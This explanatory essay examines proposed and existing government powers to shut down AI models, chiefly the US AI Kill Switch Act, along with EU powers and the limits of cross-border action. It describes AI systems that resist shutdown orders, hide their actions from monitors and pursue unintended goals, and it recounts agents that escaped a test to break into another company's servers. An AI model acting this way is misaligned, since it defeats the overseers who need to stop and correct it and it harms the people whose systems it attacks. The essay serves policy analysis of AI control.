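The US government has already effectively shut down two AI models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

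The US Congress has several proposals for such rules. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed one, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the House on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut the system down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act if a "covered incident" had occurred.

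Covered incidents include those in which a system interferes with an order to shut it down, hides its actions from monitors, or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage also counts. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

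Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order, which might begin with a milder measure such as slowing the system or disabling one ability. The company would then confirm that it had complied, and officials would check through audits or inspections. That check is valuable because a company could make the same honest mistake as OpenAI's staff, who in July reported a shutdown that had missed a checkpoint.

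A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A company that defied an order could be fined up to 20 million dollars a day.

The bill is weaker on timing. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, and the only time limit for the consultation or for carrying out the order is "as soon as practicable". The Secretary could give an emergency order only after determining that an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could be used earlier, but officials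 would have to agree on what counts as imminent.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, while the July attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The exemption makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and shouldn't have to report it every time they succeed. But that reason no longer applies once an agent leaves the test and enters someone else's computers, so the drafters could end the exemption at that point.

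On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in January, after which someone would have to introduce it again.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to install a kill switch, and would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

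Three members of the House also released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A day earlier, California had published recommendations that include the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit how far AI systems may improve themselves. The state's governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January. Bureau of AI objects that the summaries of both plans leave open what evidence would justify an order. It also calls for companies to practise their shutdowns and find out beforehand what else a shutdown would break.

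The European Union has gone further than proposals. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to ask for measures up to restricting a general-purpose model or withdrawing it from the EU market, according to Goryachev. This power is better suited to a model that officials have found to be unsafe than to an agent that is attacking someone now, because taking a product off the market doesn't by itself stop the copies its developer runs internally.

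### For and against a government switch

Supporters can argue that a company counts its own losses more carefully than other people's. In the earlier example, a false stop cost 1 million dollars and waiting cost 50 million, which put the threshold for stopping at about 2 per cent. Suppose nine tenths of that harm would fall on outsiders and the company ignored it. The company would then compare 1 million with 5 million, and its threshold would rise to

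$$\frac{1}{1+5} \approx 17\%$$

At a 10 per cent chance of danger, it would keep the system running, although stopping would be much better overall. A government could take the whole 50 million into account, and so could a company that expected to pay for the damage. Legal liability might therefore have some of the same effect without an official having to give orders.

A public authority could also act when a company refuses to stop. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both reported quickly in July, the authority might also have connected their evidence.

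In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it very unlikely that officials could use such a power to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He thinks they are more likely to misuse it or create unforeseen problems. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety.

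Thierer is right about speed in cases like the one in July. The Secretary would have had to learn of the attack, consult two other officials and send an order in the time Hugging Face, the victim, took to shut the intruders out. Thierer's point about minimum standards is weaker, because the companies had been free to compete on safety before July and OpenAI's tests still had serious gaps. Reason has long opposed most regulation, so its choice of critic isn't surprising, but that doesn't answer his objection about speed.

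The risk of misuse is more serious. The order to Anthropic in June was aimed at foreign users but cut off everyone. An official who can shut down a company's main product could also threaten to do so for political reasons, and the company would lose customers before any court ruled. A duty to publish the evidence soon after each order would help. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it.

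Paul raised a different worry. He argued that AI will soon be everywhere, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and computing thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt nearly all such software. But a hospital's program may depend on a large company's model, and would fail if that model were shut down. The bill therefore has the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. If they could do this reliably, a false stop would cause much less harm, and officials and engineers would have less reason to hesitate.

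The disagreement is mostly about who gives the order. The case for requiring companies to be able to carry one out is stronger, since a tested shutdown is useful whether an engineer, an executive or a minister orders it. The NCSC's advice that emergency controls should also cut an agent's network access applies here. A law could require regular drills in which inspectors time the shutdown and then check for copies still running.

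### Beyond one country's reach

An American order can't stop a model that people elsewhere have downloaded. Moonshot AI couldn't recall the copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines even if the Chinese government told it to. Stopping an agent running on such a copy requires finding the machine and persuading its owner, or the authorities in the country where it is located, to act.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents this year. It may be most useful for explaining an attack rather than stopping it, because players in RAND's 2025 exercises chose their response according to whom they blamed. A prompt message that an attack came from a company's runaway agents, and that the company was shutting them down, could keep a government from retaliating against the wrong party. The recipient would have to believe the message, but a government that had ordered the attack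 would have strong reason to send the same one. Technical evidence that the recipient could check would make the message more credible.

The two governments also can't use the channel to share information that neither of them has. When agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, it took nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's servers to establish where the attack had come from, even though both companies were American. If the victim had been in Shanghai, the two companies would have had less contact and less reason to trust each other.

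RAND has also studied what governments could do about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. It considered three options: nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI systems released to fight the hostile one. None looks like a dependable way to stop it. The pulse could destroy the power supplies and communications that people need to survive, while protected equipment might keep working. No single body can turn off the internet, because it consists of thousands of networks in different countries, and each would have to cooperate or be forced to. An AI released to fight another might itself be hard to stop.
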